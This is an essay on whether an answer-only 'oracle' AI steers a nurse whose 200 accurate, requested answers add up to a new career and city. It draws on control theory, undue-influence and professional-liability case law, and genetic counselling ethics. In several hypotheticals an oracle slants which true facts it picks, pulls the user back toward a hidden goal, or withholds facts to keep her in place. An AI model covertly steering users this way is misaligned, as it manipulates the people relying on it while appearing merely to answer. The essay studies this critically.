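# Whether accurate, requested answers that add up to a changed life count as steering

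## The question and what steering could mean

In discussions of artificial intelligence, an oracle is a system that answers questions and takes no other action. According to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the AI forum LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, and people regularly propose the idea as a way to make very capable systems safe. The idea appeals because a machine that cannot send money, write to anyone or move anything seems to leave every decision with the person who asks. That is less clear once the person has asked it hundreds of questions over many months, because the answers change what they believe and, in turn, what they plan to do.

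In an invented example, a hospital nurse asks an oracle roughly 200 questions over eight months. She starts with pay in other regions and later asks about retraining costs, rents elsewhere, divorce law and the symptoms of burnout. Every answer is accurate and requested, and she never asks what she should do. By the end, she lives in another city and works in another profession. The question is whether the oracle steered her.

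The oracle in the example is honest, meaning it says only what it believes is true, with its real degree of confidence. An honest system can still be mistaken, but this oracle's answers are also correct, so neither a lie nor an error can explain the nurse's move.

The LessWrong entry distinguishes a question-answerer of this kind from an advisor, which works out what someone ought to do, and from a predictor, which turns data into probabilities for future data. It also says that a question-answerer and an advisor can be hard to tell apart. "What does retraining cost?" is a question of fact. An answer that gives the cost and adds that most people at her grade earn it back within four years is still factual, but it has begun to look like advice.

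### Influence and control

Influence means making a difference to what someone believes or does, whether or not anything aims at that difference, so the weather and the price of petrol influence people too. Measuring influence requires a baseline, which is what would have happened without the system. If the nurse would otherwise have stayed on her ward, few people would dispute that the oracle influenced her a great deal.

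Control is narrower than causation. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) insisted that the two are different, and used remote control and ballistic trajectories to show it. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does, but nobody can correct its course after it is fired. Someone flying a model plane by radio can keep correcting its course until it lands.

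Engineers have the model plane in mind when they talk about control. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, Naftali Weinberger (2025) traces the engineering notion to feedback, whereas causal analysis typically links control to interventions, which change a variable from outside. The two senses are easy to confuse when discussing an oracle. Each answer intervenes on the nurse's beliefs, but that doesn't mean anything tracks where she has got to and adjusts the next answer accordingly.

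Some definitions of control are too loose to be useful here. In a forum exchange, tsvibt (2022), in *Control*, tried out several candidates, including that one element controls another when it modifies the other's state. Under some of these definitions, tsvibt noticed, any message that teaches a person something controls that person. tsvibt found this a little counterintuitive, though possibly right. Such a definition would be too broad for the nurse's case, because a railway timetable would then control every passenger who reads it, and the question about the oracle would be settled without examining the case.

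A commenter named Kennaway replied that control is what control systems do, and listed five things that must be present:

- a variable to control;
- a means of sensing it;
- a reference value for it;
- a range of actions that influence it;
- a rule that picks the action so as to shrink the gap between the sensed value and the reference value.

From here on, "control" means influence guided by an aim and corrected by feedback about the result. Slateworkers who leave wet slabs out in the frost to get thin tiles control the slate, because they act as needed to get the shape they want. Water that freezes in a crack and splits a rock has no such aim, so it controls nothing. An avalanche may flatten a village, but it doesn't control what it hits, because it would not change course to reach a village just outside its path.

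Philosophers of action have reached a similar idea in a different way. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Mikayla Kelley argues that control distinguishes what an agent does, such as winking, from what merely happens to it, such as twitching. On this account, one individual controls another's movement, under a particular description, when three conditions hold.

The aim condition requires the controller itself to represent the movement as something to bring about. A person who knocks a steering wheel while waving to a friend influences the wheel without controlling it. The modal condition excludes luck by requiring that the result would still have matched the aim had the circumstances, or the aim itself, been slightly different. If I intend to turn the wheel left and a gust of wind turns it left for me, this condition fails. The explanatory condition requires the aim to help explain why the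 match is reliable, either through facts about the controller's own body and mind or through outside means the controller uses. Someone who resolves to digest lunch will reliably do so, but this condition fails because they would have digested it anyway.

Unlike the engineers, Kelley does not require feedback, since a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly acts even though it cannot correct the shot. But Kelley does require an inner representation of the goal, which the engineers do not. Kelley quotes Dennett, who wrote in 1984 that a controller's states must include desires, or at least something like desires, about the states of something else.

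### A map, a thermostat, a teacher and the oracle

A map influences a walker but fails both tests, because it has no aim and doesn't change when the walker takes a wrong turn. A mapmaker who leaves out a footpath to keep strangers off his field does have an aim, and the map is his means. If the omission works dependably, he controls the walkers on Kelley's account, under the description "keeping off the field". On the engineering account, he controls them only if he watches the field and revises the next edition in response.

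The verdicts are reversed for a thermostat. It has all five of Kennaway's parts, each visible, so an engineer would call it a standard case of control. Kelley finds heating and cooling systems an unclear case, because they may have aims only in our way of speaking, and any aims they do have may belong to whoever built them. The second doubt also applies to any oracle with a company behind it.

A teacher who sets exercises in long division, marks them and uses the pupil's mistakes to choose the next one passes both tests. But whether she controls the result depends on how it is described. She controls the pupil's learning of long division but has little control over whether the pupil becomes an engineer twenty years later, even if that would not have happened without the lessons. Nor is such control wrong in itself, since pupils and parents ask for it.

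The oracle has three of the five parts on Kennaway's list. The variable would be the nurse's plans. Her questions are the sensor, because a woman who asks about divorce law in March and about rents in another city in May has revealed a lot about her plans. The oracle also has a range of actions, since most questions have more than one true answer. Through selection, the choice of which true things to say, it can start with the shortage of nurses or the cost of a move. The example includes no reference value for her life and no rule for picking answers that bring her closer to it.

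The transcript alone would not show whether they were there. An oracle that aimed to get her out of nursing could have given the same 200 answers as an oracle with no aim. When Kennaway offered his list as an account of minds, tsvibt objected that nobody can yet look at a mind and point to the reference value. The same objection applies to an opaque AI system. Researchers have proposed formal tests for agency to get around this, and there is also a simpler behavioural test. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) follows the philosopher Ernest Nagel in holding that everything goal-directed, with or without intentions, has persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after being disturbed, and plasticity is the tendency to find that course from different starting points.

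Suppose that in the fifth month the ward promotes the nurse and she begins to ask about senior posts. If the oracle's answers follow her new questions, that is evidence against the oracle having an aim. If its answers about promotion keep bringing up burnout and cheap rents, whatever she asks, something is pulling her back to her earlier course. Weinberger points out that typical feedback mechanisms do not hold their variables constant, so a wavering course would not show that the oracle has no aim.

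On Kelley's account, foreseen side effects count as aims, so someone who bombs an ammunition plant, expecting but not intending civilian deaths, brings about those deaths as an action. A capable oracle might well foresee that an accurate answer about pay will help lead the nurse to leave. If it aims to answer and foresees that she will leave as a result, it may meet the aim condition even if it doesn't want her to leave. I would put more weight on the explanatory condition. If the oracle would have given the same answer without forecasting her reaction, it is hard to say what the forecast explains.

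The nurse has aims too, and she uses the oracle to pursue them. Kelley accepts that people can control things through machines and other agents, and that two parties can control one movement together. In one example, a mind-reading doctor taps your knee because he knows you intend to kick. If you know nothing about him, you do not control the kick. But if you know what he will do and form your intention in order to use him, you both control it, in different ways and to different degrees. So even if the nurse controlled her move, the oracle could also have controlled it.

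### Three views of steering

Steering is the disputed word. It is at least influence that gives a life a direction, and people disagree about what else it takes.

On the consent view, influence counts as steering only if it goes beyond what the person asked for or agreed to. The nurse asked for all 200 answers and received nothing else, so the initial conclusion is that the oracle did not steer her.

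On the autonomy view, influence is steering when the resulting choices are no longer the person's own. The first verdict is again that the answers did not steer her, provided she weighed them herself and left for reasons she would stand by.

On the outcome view, influence is steering to the extent that it changes where the person ends up. The answers therefore count as steering, especially if the baseline is another eight months on the ward.

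None of these verdicts is secure. Manipulation is a problem for the consent view because it may make consent invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that medical ethicists widely hold that it does, but agree far less about which kinds of influence are manipulative. The entry also notes that philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion. The oracle fits awkwardly into that scheme because it neither forces anything on the nurse nor argues for anything, yet it gives her accurate answers, which a rational persuader would also use.

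For the autonomy view, much depends on how the nurse treated the answers, including her reliance, meaning the share of her behaviour that follows the system's advice without her own check. Dennett raises a consideration separate from accuracy. He agrees with Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings, but takes loving your strings to mean guarding them against anyone who would make a puppet of you. He argues that this requires keeping your thinking private, whereas the nurse has shown hers to the oracle 200 times.

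Like other loose definitions, the outcome view risks counting too much as steering. If changing where someone ends up is enough, a good librarian steers her readers and a timetable steers the people who use it. Defenders of the view can reply that steering comes in degrees and that a timetable steers very little. They can also decline to look for an aim. tsvibt takes a similar position on minds in general, not assuming that a mind that pushes the world in some direction must represent that direction somewhere inside itself.

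### From one answer to two hundred

Even if no single answer steered the nurse, the oracle may still have steered her through the series as a whole. A series can lack a property that each of its answers has, just as a long walk can consist entirely of short steps.

The nurse consented to each answer by asking for it, but not to their combined effect, because none of her questions was about that.

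The combined effect of the answers on the outcome also isn't the sum of their individual effects. Suppose that 150 of the 200 answers made leaving look better, and that any 100 of those would have been enough to make her leave. She would still have left if any one answer had been missing, even though she would have stayed if she had received none of them.

A slant can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose each question has two equally good true answers, one of which favours leaving, and the oracle picks that one six times in ten. Nobody could find fault with any single answer. Over 200 questions, an even-handed oracle would pick the answer that favours leaving about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 7, and would reach 120 in only about three of every thousand such series. The slanted oracle would average 120. The slant might come only from the order in which the oracle's sources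 list the facts, in which case the series would have a direction but there would still be no control.

The opposite mistake is to infer control from the size of the change. In *The Contours of Control*, Joshua Shepherd describes a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run and hits one. The result matches his intention perfectly, but he did not exercise control in hitting it. Shepherd measures an agent's control in carrying out an intention by how often the agent succeeds across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. If a darts player hits the bullseye in 11 of 100 such circumstances and lands within five inches of it in 82, his control is 0.11 by the first standard and 0.82 by the second, easier one.

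The nurse moved only once, which isn't enough to show how much control the oracle had over her move, assuming it had any intention about it. Measuring that control would require rerunning the eight months many times, with a kinder ward manager, a more expensive city or a different first question, and counting how often she left.

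## Undue influence and the scope of a request: the consent view in the courts

Someone who holds the consent view only needs to check whether the oracle gave the nurse anything she didn't ask for, and doesn't need to rerun her eight months.

On that test, it is hard to see what she could complain of. The oracle did not intrude on her thinking, because she asked every question herself. It put no pressure on her, because it had no hold over her job, her money or her marriage, and she could have ignored any of its answers. None of those answers was false, so she was not deceived about what she was agreeing to.

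A defender of the consent view can add that interference would be worse. Suppose the oracle had noticed in the fifth month where her questions were heading and had stopped mentioning the better pay elsewhere, to keep her on the ward. On the consent view, this protective omission would be steering because she had not asked for it, while the full answer would not be. Anyone who thinks the answers steered her should also be able to say which of the 200 true answers the oracle should have withheld.

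English law has no doctrine of steering, but judges have held that a gift can be willing and still not free. They have also had to decide whether a professional who supplies one fact is responsible for the whole decision a client bases on it, and have largely accepted that the decision belongs to the client.

### A willing gift to a sisterhood

In 1868 a priest introduced Miss Allcard, a 26-year-old who had just inherited money from her father, to an Anglican sisterhood that worked among London's poor. Allen (2022), in *Allcard v Skinner*, a study of the later court case, reports that she formally joined in 1870 and accepted a vow of poverty and a rule of obedience. From 1871 she gave large sums and railway stock to the Mother Superior, who spent the money on the sisterhood's religious and charitable work. Members needed the superior's consent to seek advice from outsiders. When Miss Allcard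 spoke of leaving, the superior told her that she had bound herself for life. She left anyway in 1879, became a Catholic, and in 1885 sued to recover gifts worth £10,171, about £1.3 million in 2020 money.

Nobody had tricked her. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the trial had shown her to be unusually intelligent and that she had taken good advice, though not legal advice. The trial judge, Mr Justice Kekewich, found no undue influence. He gave most weight to how she came to join. She had known the vows and rules when she joined, and her brother, a barrister, had advised her. This reasoning is very nearly the consent view: she knew the terms and agreed to them, and the gifts followed from them.

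The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning in an appeal about two gifts of railway stock made in 1874. Lord Justice Bowen thought Miss Allcard's original intention relevant but not crucial. He gave more weight to her condition when she made each gift, and by 1874 she was living under obedience and could not freely consult an outsider. Because of the religious relationship, the judges presumed that the superior had influence over her. The superior therefore had to show that the gifts were nonetheless free, and she could not. The judges found no pressure and no private gain, and Lord Justice Lindley stressed that the restraints on Miss Allcard were "the result of her own free choice". He also noted that her vow did not oblige her to give to the sisterhood, since she could have given everything to the poor. But he concluded that she must have felt that the superior expected something.

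Miss Allcard lost all the same, because she had waited six years after leaving before she asked for the money.

An Australian court later applied the same ideas to a case closer to the nurse's. In *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna* (2002), a follower of Hare Krishna gave away her family home, worth $87,000, largely because of scripture she had read about giving. The recipients had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood the teaching. As Allen recounts, the judge found undue influence even though he saw no exploitation or impropriety.

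Allen criticises Kekewich for considering only the earliest point in the relationship, and modern courts for hardly considering the initial consent at all. Both criticisms seem fair in the nurse's case. Her free choice to start the first conversation is evidence about the 200th answer, but it cannot settle whether she was still choosing freely eight months later.

### What independent advice has to achieve

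The modern rules come from the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals together. In seven of them, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's business debts and later said that he had unduly influenced her. Four of the seven wives, not including Mrs Etridge, won their appeals.

Lord Nicholls, in the leading opinion, explained when judges may infer undue influence without direct proof. The complainant must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then provide one. Without the second requirement, Lord Nicholls observed, every child's Christmas present to a parent would be suspect. For some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, judges presume influence and allow nobody to deny it, but they do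 not presume that anyone abused it.

The nurse meets the first requirement, since few people put 200 questions to a source they do not trust. But her move hardly calls for an explanation, because people who are worn out by their work and thinking about divorce do change jobs and cities. Signing her savings over to the company that runs the oracle would have called for one.

Lord Nicholls's remarks on outside advice pose a problem for the consent view. A solicitor's advice normally brings a client to understand what she is about to do, but she may understand it completely and still act under someone's influence. The court must therefore ask whether the advice had "an emancipating effect". Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, a report of a later dispute over a gift, applies the same test. A solicitor's participation did not guarantee that the gift was made freely, because the advice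 had to free the giver's judgement. An accurate oracle also provides understanding, so if the courts' reasoning holds, the truth of its 200 answers does not prove that the person who asked for them acted freely.

The law requires only modest advice. The solicitor must meet the wife without her husband and explain in plain language what the documents mean, including that she could lose her home. He must also explain the size of the risk, tell her clearly that she has a choice, and check whether she wants to go ahead. He need not approve of the transaction. Lord Nicholls insisted that a wife may enter a financially unwise transaction for her own reasons, which strongly supports the consent view. Even so, lawyers for the wives argued that such advice was often a charade, and Lord Nicholls called its quality the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals.

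The cases disagree about whether undue influence requires misuse, which matters a good deal for an oracle. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence means influence that someone has misused. Yet in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002, available on BAILII), Sir Martin Nourse complained of continuing misconceptions about this area and returned to a statement from the Allcard appeal that wrongdoing by the recipient is not the court's reason for intervening. An oracle with no aims can hardly exert undue influence if misuse is required, but its innocence does not help if a position of unchecked influence is enough.

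### The mountaineer's knee

Judges have been more lenient with people who only supply facts. The House of Lords case *South Australian Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd* (1996), known as SAAMCO, concerned lenders who had lent against property that valuers had carelessly overvalued. The lenders would not have lent at all if they had known the true value. The property market then fell, which greatly increased their losses, and the Court of Appeal made the valuers pay for the fall as well. The valuers replied that they estimate a price on a given day and do not predict future prices.

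Lord Hoffmann sided with them. A valuation is one part of what a lender considers, and the valuer does not normally know the rest, such as how much money the lender has or why the interest rate appeals. During the argument he had offered an illustration, which the UK Supreme Court's *BPE Solicitors and another v Hughes-Holland* (2017) quotes in full. A mountaineer is worried about his knee, and a doctor examines it carelessly and says it is fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have called off and suffers a mountaineering injury that has nothing to do with his knee.

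The doctor's mistake is a cause of the injury, because without it the man would have stayed at home. But the doctor is not liable for it. If the information had been correct and the knee sound, the man would have gone on the same expedition and suffered the same injury, so the injury is not a consequence of the information being wrong. The same test limits a valuer's liability to the size of the error. One of the valuers in SAAMCO valued a property at £15 million when it was worth £5 million, so the ceiling was £10 million, which happened to cover the lender's whole loss. If the valuation had been £6 million, the ceiling would have been £1 million, however far the market fell.

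Lord Hoffmann contrasted a duty to provide information with a duty to advise on what to do. An adviser who takes on the whole decision must consider everything relevant to it and, if careless, is liable for all foreseeable losses. In *Hughes-Holland*, Lord Sumption conceded that these labels were poor, since most advice conveys information and a professional's information is usually a kind of advice. He based the distinction on who does what, so that if the client identifies the other considerations and makes the overall assessment, the decision is the client's.

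This holds even when the information is decisive. Lord Sumption endorsed an earlier judgment about lawyers who wrongly told a bank that a Norwegian local authority had the legal power to borrow. The bank would not have lent without that assurance, but the lawyers had still supplied only one element of its decision. His example at the other end of the range was a financial adviser who tells a client whether to buy a particular share.

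These cases strongly support the consent view. The nurse chose what to ask about and weighed the answers herself, so the decision to leave was hers under Lord Sumption's test, even if the figure for retraining costs tipped it. But one of Lord Hoffmann's reasons applies less as she asks more questions. The valuer knew little about the lender's other considerations, whereas by the 150th question the oracle knows about the nurse's pay, rent, marriage and health. If it also starts to mention considerations she has not raised, it takes over part of the choice of what to consider, which helped make the decision hers.

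The UK Supreme Court's *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021) weakened the distinction further. From 2006 the accountants Grant Thornton wrongly told a small building society that it could use hedge accounting. Relying on this, the society bought long-term interest rate swaps, contracts meant to protect it against changes in its borrowing costs. When the error was discovered in 2013, the society's accounts showed too little capital to satisfy its regulator, and it paid over £32 million to get out of the swaps. The lower courts had refused to make the accountants pay that sum. The Supreme Court reversed them, but halved the damages because the society had been overambitious.

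The justices asked what the advice was for. The society wanted to know whether hedge accounting would let it run its planned business within the regulator's limits, and it lost money because the answer was wrong on that point. The justices said the distinction between information and advice was not a "rigid straitjacket". The new wording may not change many results. Dias, Parker and Wijewardane (2024) asked nearly three years later whether anything had changed, in *Scope of Duty in 2024*, a paper for a Commercial Court seminar.

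On the consent view, the purpose of a request is a better guide to its scope than its literal wording. When a question about rents in another city comes in May, after months of questions about retraining and divorce, its purpose is evident. Including the cost of moving falls within that purpose, but including how many nurses regret staying in the profession probably doesn't.

### Why liability does not settle steering

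Neither group of cases fits the nurse's situation exactly. In *Allcard v Skinner*, Lord Justice Bowen described the rule as a restraint on the conscience of the person who receives a gift, and a court that applies it makes that person give the property back. The oracle received nothing from the nurse's move, so a court could not restore her old life by ordering the oracle to return something. The oracle's owner may earn more when she asks more questions, but that benefit comes from the questions, not the move.

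In SAAMCO and Grant Thornton, the courts had to decide how much of a loss to attribute to wrong information. If the oracle's answers were correct, it would owe her nothing, however much they affected her life. So the lack of liability is no reason to think that the answers didn't change its course.

The judges treated responsibility and influence as separate questions. In SAAMCO everyone accepted that the lenders would not have lent without the valuations. In *Allcard v Skinner* the superior failed to show that the gifts were free but kept them because the claim came too late. A court can therefore find that someone's influence was decisive, or even undue, and still order no payment, so a finding of no liability does not show that the person did not steer.

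### The man who turned the dial

The cases also leave open whether consent to every step amounts to consent to the whole. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Once a week he may stay where he is or move up one setting and collect $10,000, but he may never move down. At the start of each week he may also try out the settings and compare them, after which the dial returns to where it was.

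Each week the offer looks good, because $10,000 is a lot of money for a change he can't feel. If he accepts every time, he will reach the top after 1,000 weeks, a little over nineteen years, with $10 million. By then he will be in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. He consents to every step, nobody lies to him, and he can feel in advance what the high settings are like, so he knows more about where he will end up than the nurse did.

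Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look better when he gets there. To do that, he has to judge the series as a whole while he can still change the outcome.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997), in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence*, replied that Quinn's argument goes wrong and that ordinary theories of rational choice can handle the case. A simple version of such a reply uses arithmetic. Let *c(n)* be the amount of money that would just compensate the man for the pain at setting *n*, so that *c*(0) = 0. Since he would give up $10 million to be rid of the pain at the top setting, *c*(1,000) is more than $10 million. But *c*(1,000) is also the total of the 1,000 increases in *c* from one setting to the next, so at least one increase must be more than $10,000. The $10,000 he received for that step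 did not fully compensate him for the added pain, even if he could not feel which step it was.

The reply works only if pain and money can be measured on a single scale, which Quinn's man might deny. Even if it works, it does not show that agreeing to each step amounts to agreeing to the result. It implies that the man misjudged the harm of at least one step he agreed to and could not have noticed at the time. A defender may say that people are free to make bad bargains, as Lord Nicholls said of the wives. That is true, and it supports the man's right to turn the dial, but it does not show that he ever agreed to end up in agony.

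Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) took a different view in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Wanting a life fairly free of pain is a vague project, like wanting to write a good book, and no single step ruins it, just as no single afternoon off ruins the book. Each step may be permissible by itself, but a man who never stops has still failed at his project. If they are right, one has to assess the series separately from its steps, and consent to the series would also have to be separate from consent to each step.

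Unlike Quinn's man, the nurse can go back for most of the eight months, since an answer about rents doesn't commit her to anything. She may also be happy in her new city, whereas his regret is part of the story. And she produced her own series by asking questions, while somebody designed his series of offers. But he knew from the start that there was a dial and how high it went, while she saw only the next question.

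### How far a request reaches

Onora O'Neill (2003), in *Some Limits of Informed Consent*, pointed out that people consent to things under a description, so consent to a treatment does not automatically extend to whatever the treatment brings about. The same goes for combinations. If a patient agrees to take one drug for her heart and another for her sleep, and the two are safe separately but dangerous together, she hasn't agreed to take the combination unless she knows about the danger.

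Tom Dougherty (2021) argued in *The Scope of Consent* that the actions a consent permits depend on the evidence about how to interpret it. On this approach, the nurse's earlier questions are evidence of what she asked for, which neither her private hopes nor the wording of one question can settle. If her questions suggest that she is working out how to leave, she has permitted answers that help her leave. But if she keeps asking how other nurses recover from burnout and stay, answers that dwell on leaving go beyond her request, even if they are true.

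The evidence also changes with her circumstances. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) notes that a person who is not vulnerable in January may become vulnerable by March, after a divorce or a lost job. It argues that harm from chatbots often arises over the course of a relationship, even when each reply is acceptable on its own, and that the system can end up making decisions for users without their noticing. The argument is conceptual and mainly concerns chatbots that act like caring companions, so it applies only partly to an oracle that quotes rents. But it gives a modern reason for Lord Justice Bowen's rule about timing. The nurse's calm request in January may not cover the same kind of answer in March, when she is exhausted.

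### What the consent view needs

On the consent view, no single answer steered the nurse. Whether she also accepted wherever the answers together might lead her depends on facts the transcript may not contain.

One such fact is whether she could foresee the direction. If by the fifth month the oracle could have predicted her resignation and she could not, she was agreeing to less than it was giving her. Telling her would fix this, but an oracle speaks only when asked, and on a strict reading an unrequested warning would itself go beyond her consent. She could consent to warnings in advance by asking at the outset for each answer to mention any large decision that her questions seem to be approaching.

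She would also need a chance to review the series while she could still turn back. Quinn's man needs to fix his stopping point before he starts, and the solicitor in Etridge has to check whether the wife wishes to proceed before she signs. The nurse could do her review before she resigns or gives up her lease, by reading all her questions in order and asking herself whether she would have agreed in January to a course of inquiry that ended here. If she would have, she comes much closer to consenting to the whole series.

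Other advisers matter most, because an oracle cannot independently check its own influence. No rule kept the nurse from talking to her sister or her union, so she was far freer in that respect than Miss Allcard. But if she stopped asking them because the oracle was quicker, habit can have the same effect as a rule. A second oracle would not help much if it had learned from the same sources and ordered the facts in the same way. Lord Nicholls treated whether outside advice had freed the person who received it as a question to be decided on the evidence in each case. For the nurse, that depends on whether anyone else ever gave her a reason to stay that she seriously considered.

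## Genetic counselling: the autonomy view and the ideal of neutral information

Genetic counsellors have faced a version of the nurse's problem for decades. Clients ask them about inherited disease, and the counsellors explain what a condition is, how likely it is to appear in a family and what a test could show. The information is as accurate as current science allows, and after hearing it some clients decide not to have children. For much of its history the profession has tried to inform people without influencing their decisions.

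The ideal of neutral information comes from the same concern as the autonomy view, that a choice should remain the person's own. To meet it, a counsellor has to know whether information can be neutral at all and what makes a decision someone's own.

### Where non-directiveness came from

The American geneticist Sheldon Reed introduced the term "genetic counseling" in 1947. According to Wolff and Jung's *Nondirectiveness and Genetic Counseling* (1995), he wanted to keep the work separate from eugenics, the movement to improve populations by controlling who had children, and feared that people would reject anything that looked like it. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson recall in *Ethics in genetic counselling* (2018) that eugenics led to forced sterilisation in Sweden and the United States, and to the killing of patients in Nazi Germany. They conclude that a genetic service may benefit a population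 only as a by-product of helping the people who come to it.

Wolff and Jung add that many early counsellors were biologists, who had never learned the doctor's habit of telling patients what to do. Psychologists and social workers later brought in the methods of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who had drawn up rules for therapists who did not want to direct their clients. These influences led to non-directiveness, which Elwyn, Gray and Clarke (2000), in *Shared decision making and non-directiveness in genetic counselling*, describe as helping clients reach the best decision from their own point of view, without guiding them towards any particular one.

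For *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* (2022), Chańska and Grunt-Mejer asked Polish clinical geneticists to define non-directiveness, and 31 did. Twenty-one mentioned giving the patient full and true information, and 21 mentioned having no influence on the patient's decision. A geneticist can do both only if the facts alone influence the decision, and not how the geneticist selects and phrases them.

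Their goals also conflicted. Wolff and Jung cite a survey of medical geneticists in 19 countries. All of them named helping individuals decide as an aim of counselling, 97% named preventing genetic disease, and 54% named reducing the number of carriers. A geneticist who wants fewer carriers has a preference about what the client does, even if she hides it.

### Clarke's argument about offers

Angus Clarke, a clinical geneticist in Cardiff, thought that even a counsellor with no such preference could not be neutral about prenatal testing. Clarke (1991), in *Is non-directive genetic counselling possible?*, argued that offering a test suggests that accepting it is sensible, since clinics don't normally offer things they consider pointless. For many of the conditions in question, the only thing a doctor can do after a bad result is end the pregnancy, so the offer suggests that termination is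 sensible too. Because this message comes from the setting, even a scrupulous counsellor conveys it. Clarke did not want to convey it himself. According to West (1993), in *Born Imperfect*, he held that medical geneticists should aim at the welfare of people with genetic disorders, and did not count preventing those disorders through termination among their main aims.

Wording can add to the effect. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson warn against telling a pregnant woman that a test is there to reassure her, or that most people have the test. The second remark may well be true, and it resembles the oracle's comment that most people at the nurse's grade earn back the cost of retraining within four years.

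The pressure from an offer can be weak, though. Fewer than 20% of people who know they are at risk of Huntington's disease take the test that would tell them whether they will get it. Clarke's argument fits routine antenatal screening much better, because there the appointments follow one another and a woman has to do something to opt out. A better test can make opting out harder. Women who didn't want screening could once cite the risk of miscarriage from an invasive procedure, and a simple blood test takes that excuse away. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson admit that nobody knows how many women relied on it.

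An oracle's answer can work like an offer, even though the nurse starts every exchange. If she asks how other nurses cope with night shifts and the oracle mentions that many move into school nursing, she gains an option and a hint that it is reasonable.

### What counsellors said on tape

Susan Michie and colleagues (1997) compared the ideal with practice in *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling*. In transcripts of 131 consultations, they counted the statements in which counsellors gave advice, made a judgement or reinforced something the client had said. The average consultation contained 5.8 pieces of advice, 5.8 judgements and 1.7 reinforcing statements, or about one directive statement every few minutes in an ordinary appointment. Neither the counsellors nor their clients described the sessions as uniformly non-directive.

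The counts show that counsellors fell short of their own standard, but not that any client decided differently as a result. A raw count also gives a suggestion to bring a partner along the same weight as a suggestion to end a pregnancy. A count of zero would not have proved that a session was neutral either. Eichinger, Elger and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland*, interviewed 20 geneticists, many of whom said true non-directiveness was impossible because their choice of facts and words, and even their faces, revealed their opinions. One said that he or she now states an opinion at the outset, because most parents will read one into the conversation anyway. An oracle has no face and could give 200 answers without offering advice, but it would still have to choose its facts and words.

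### What people changed after a test for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age and is eventually fatal. Each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. When Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson wrote, a positive result did not lead to any useful treatment, so people took the test only for the information.

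A client who asks for the test at their clinic normally has at least two meetings, about a month apart, before a third appointment for the test itself. The staff ask why she wants to know now and not next year, how she has coped with distress before, and whom she would tell. They consider it crucial to ask how knowing would change her life in the years before any symptoms appear.

Gerry Evers-Kiebooms and colleagues (2002), in *Predictive DNA-testing for Huntington's disease and reproductive decision making*, followed clients of seven European centres and found that 14% of those with the mutation had a pregnancy after the result, against 28% of those without it. Among people who had given family planning as a reason for taking the test, the figures were 39% and 69%.

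Because chance decides who inherits the mutation, this is close to a natural experiment. Both groups asked the same clinics the same question, and they differed mainly in the true answer they received. The comparison doesn't show what either group would have done without a test, and follow-up research in this field tends to lose participants who received bad news. Still, the gap is large, and few people would attribute it to a counsellor's tone of voice.

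The autonomy view leads to a sensible verdict here. In percentage points, the answer made the most difference to the people who had taken the test to decide about children, and they wanted their plans to depend on the result. So a true answer can change a life enormously without making it any less the person's own, and on this view the size of the change in the nurse's life is no evidence against the oracle.

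### From neutrality to guided deliberation

The profession has since moved away from neutrality in more than one direction. Wolff and Jung proposed in 1995 that counsellors treat their work as a process of influence that everyone involved wants, and learn to check how the client is responding to it. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson defend what they call active non-directiveness. They try to influence how patients reach a decision but not the decision itself, so they challenge people, raise possibilities that patients have avoided and sometimes hope to change a patient's mind about being ready for a test. By the engineers' definition, this is control over the quality of patients' thinking.

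Schupmann, Jamal and Berkman (2020), in *Re-examining the Ethics of Genetic Counselling in the Genomic Era*, go further and want counsellors to give clear guidance on how best to obtain and use genetic information. Jamal makes the same case in *Re-examining Nondirectiveness*, an article from the US National Society of Genetic Counselors, where she calls recommendations desirable as well as acceptable. Part of the reason is that genetic findings now affect treatment far more often than they did. One geneticist whom Eichinger and colleagues interviewed could not in good conscience stay non-directive about spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease for which therapies may exist. Some newer guidelines omit the term "non-directive", but German and Swiss law still requires non-directive counselling before prenatal and presymptomatic tests.

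Clients have also asked for guidance. *‘It’s a nightmare’* (2023), an interview study on consent to children's genome sequencing, reports that parents often ask the geneticist, "What would you do?" Some geneticists never answer. Others answer when the parents seem helpless, and a few describe what other parents chose.

Supplying facts on request is not the model of respect in any of these positions. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson say that a professional who did only that would be abandoning the patient. By their standard, the problem with the nurse's oracle would be that it did too little, since in eight months it never asked her why she wanted to know.

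### Endorsement and history

If neutral information is unattainable, defenders of the autonomy view need another way to tell which influenced choices still belong to the person. An older test is whether she endorses, on reflection, what moves her. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, compared two addicts who both crave a drug. One hates the craving and wishes it did not drive him. The other is glad of it and would want it back if it faded, so only he is acting on a desire he has made his own.

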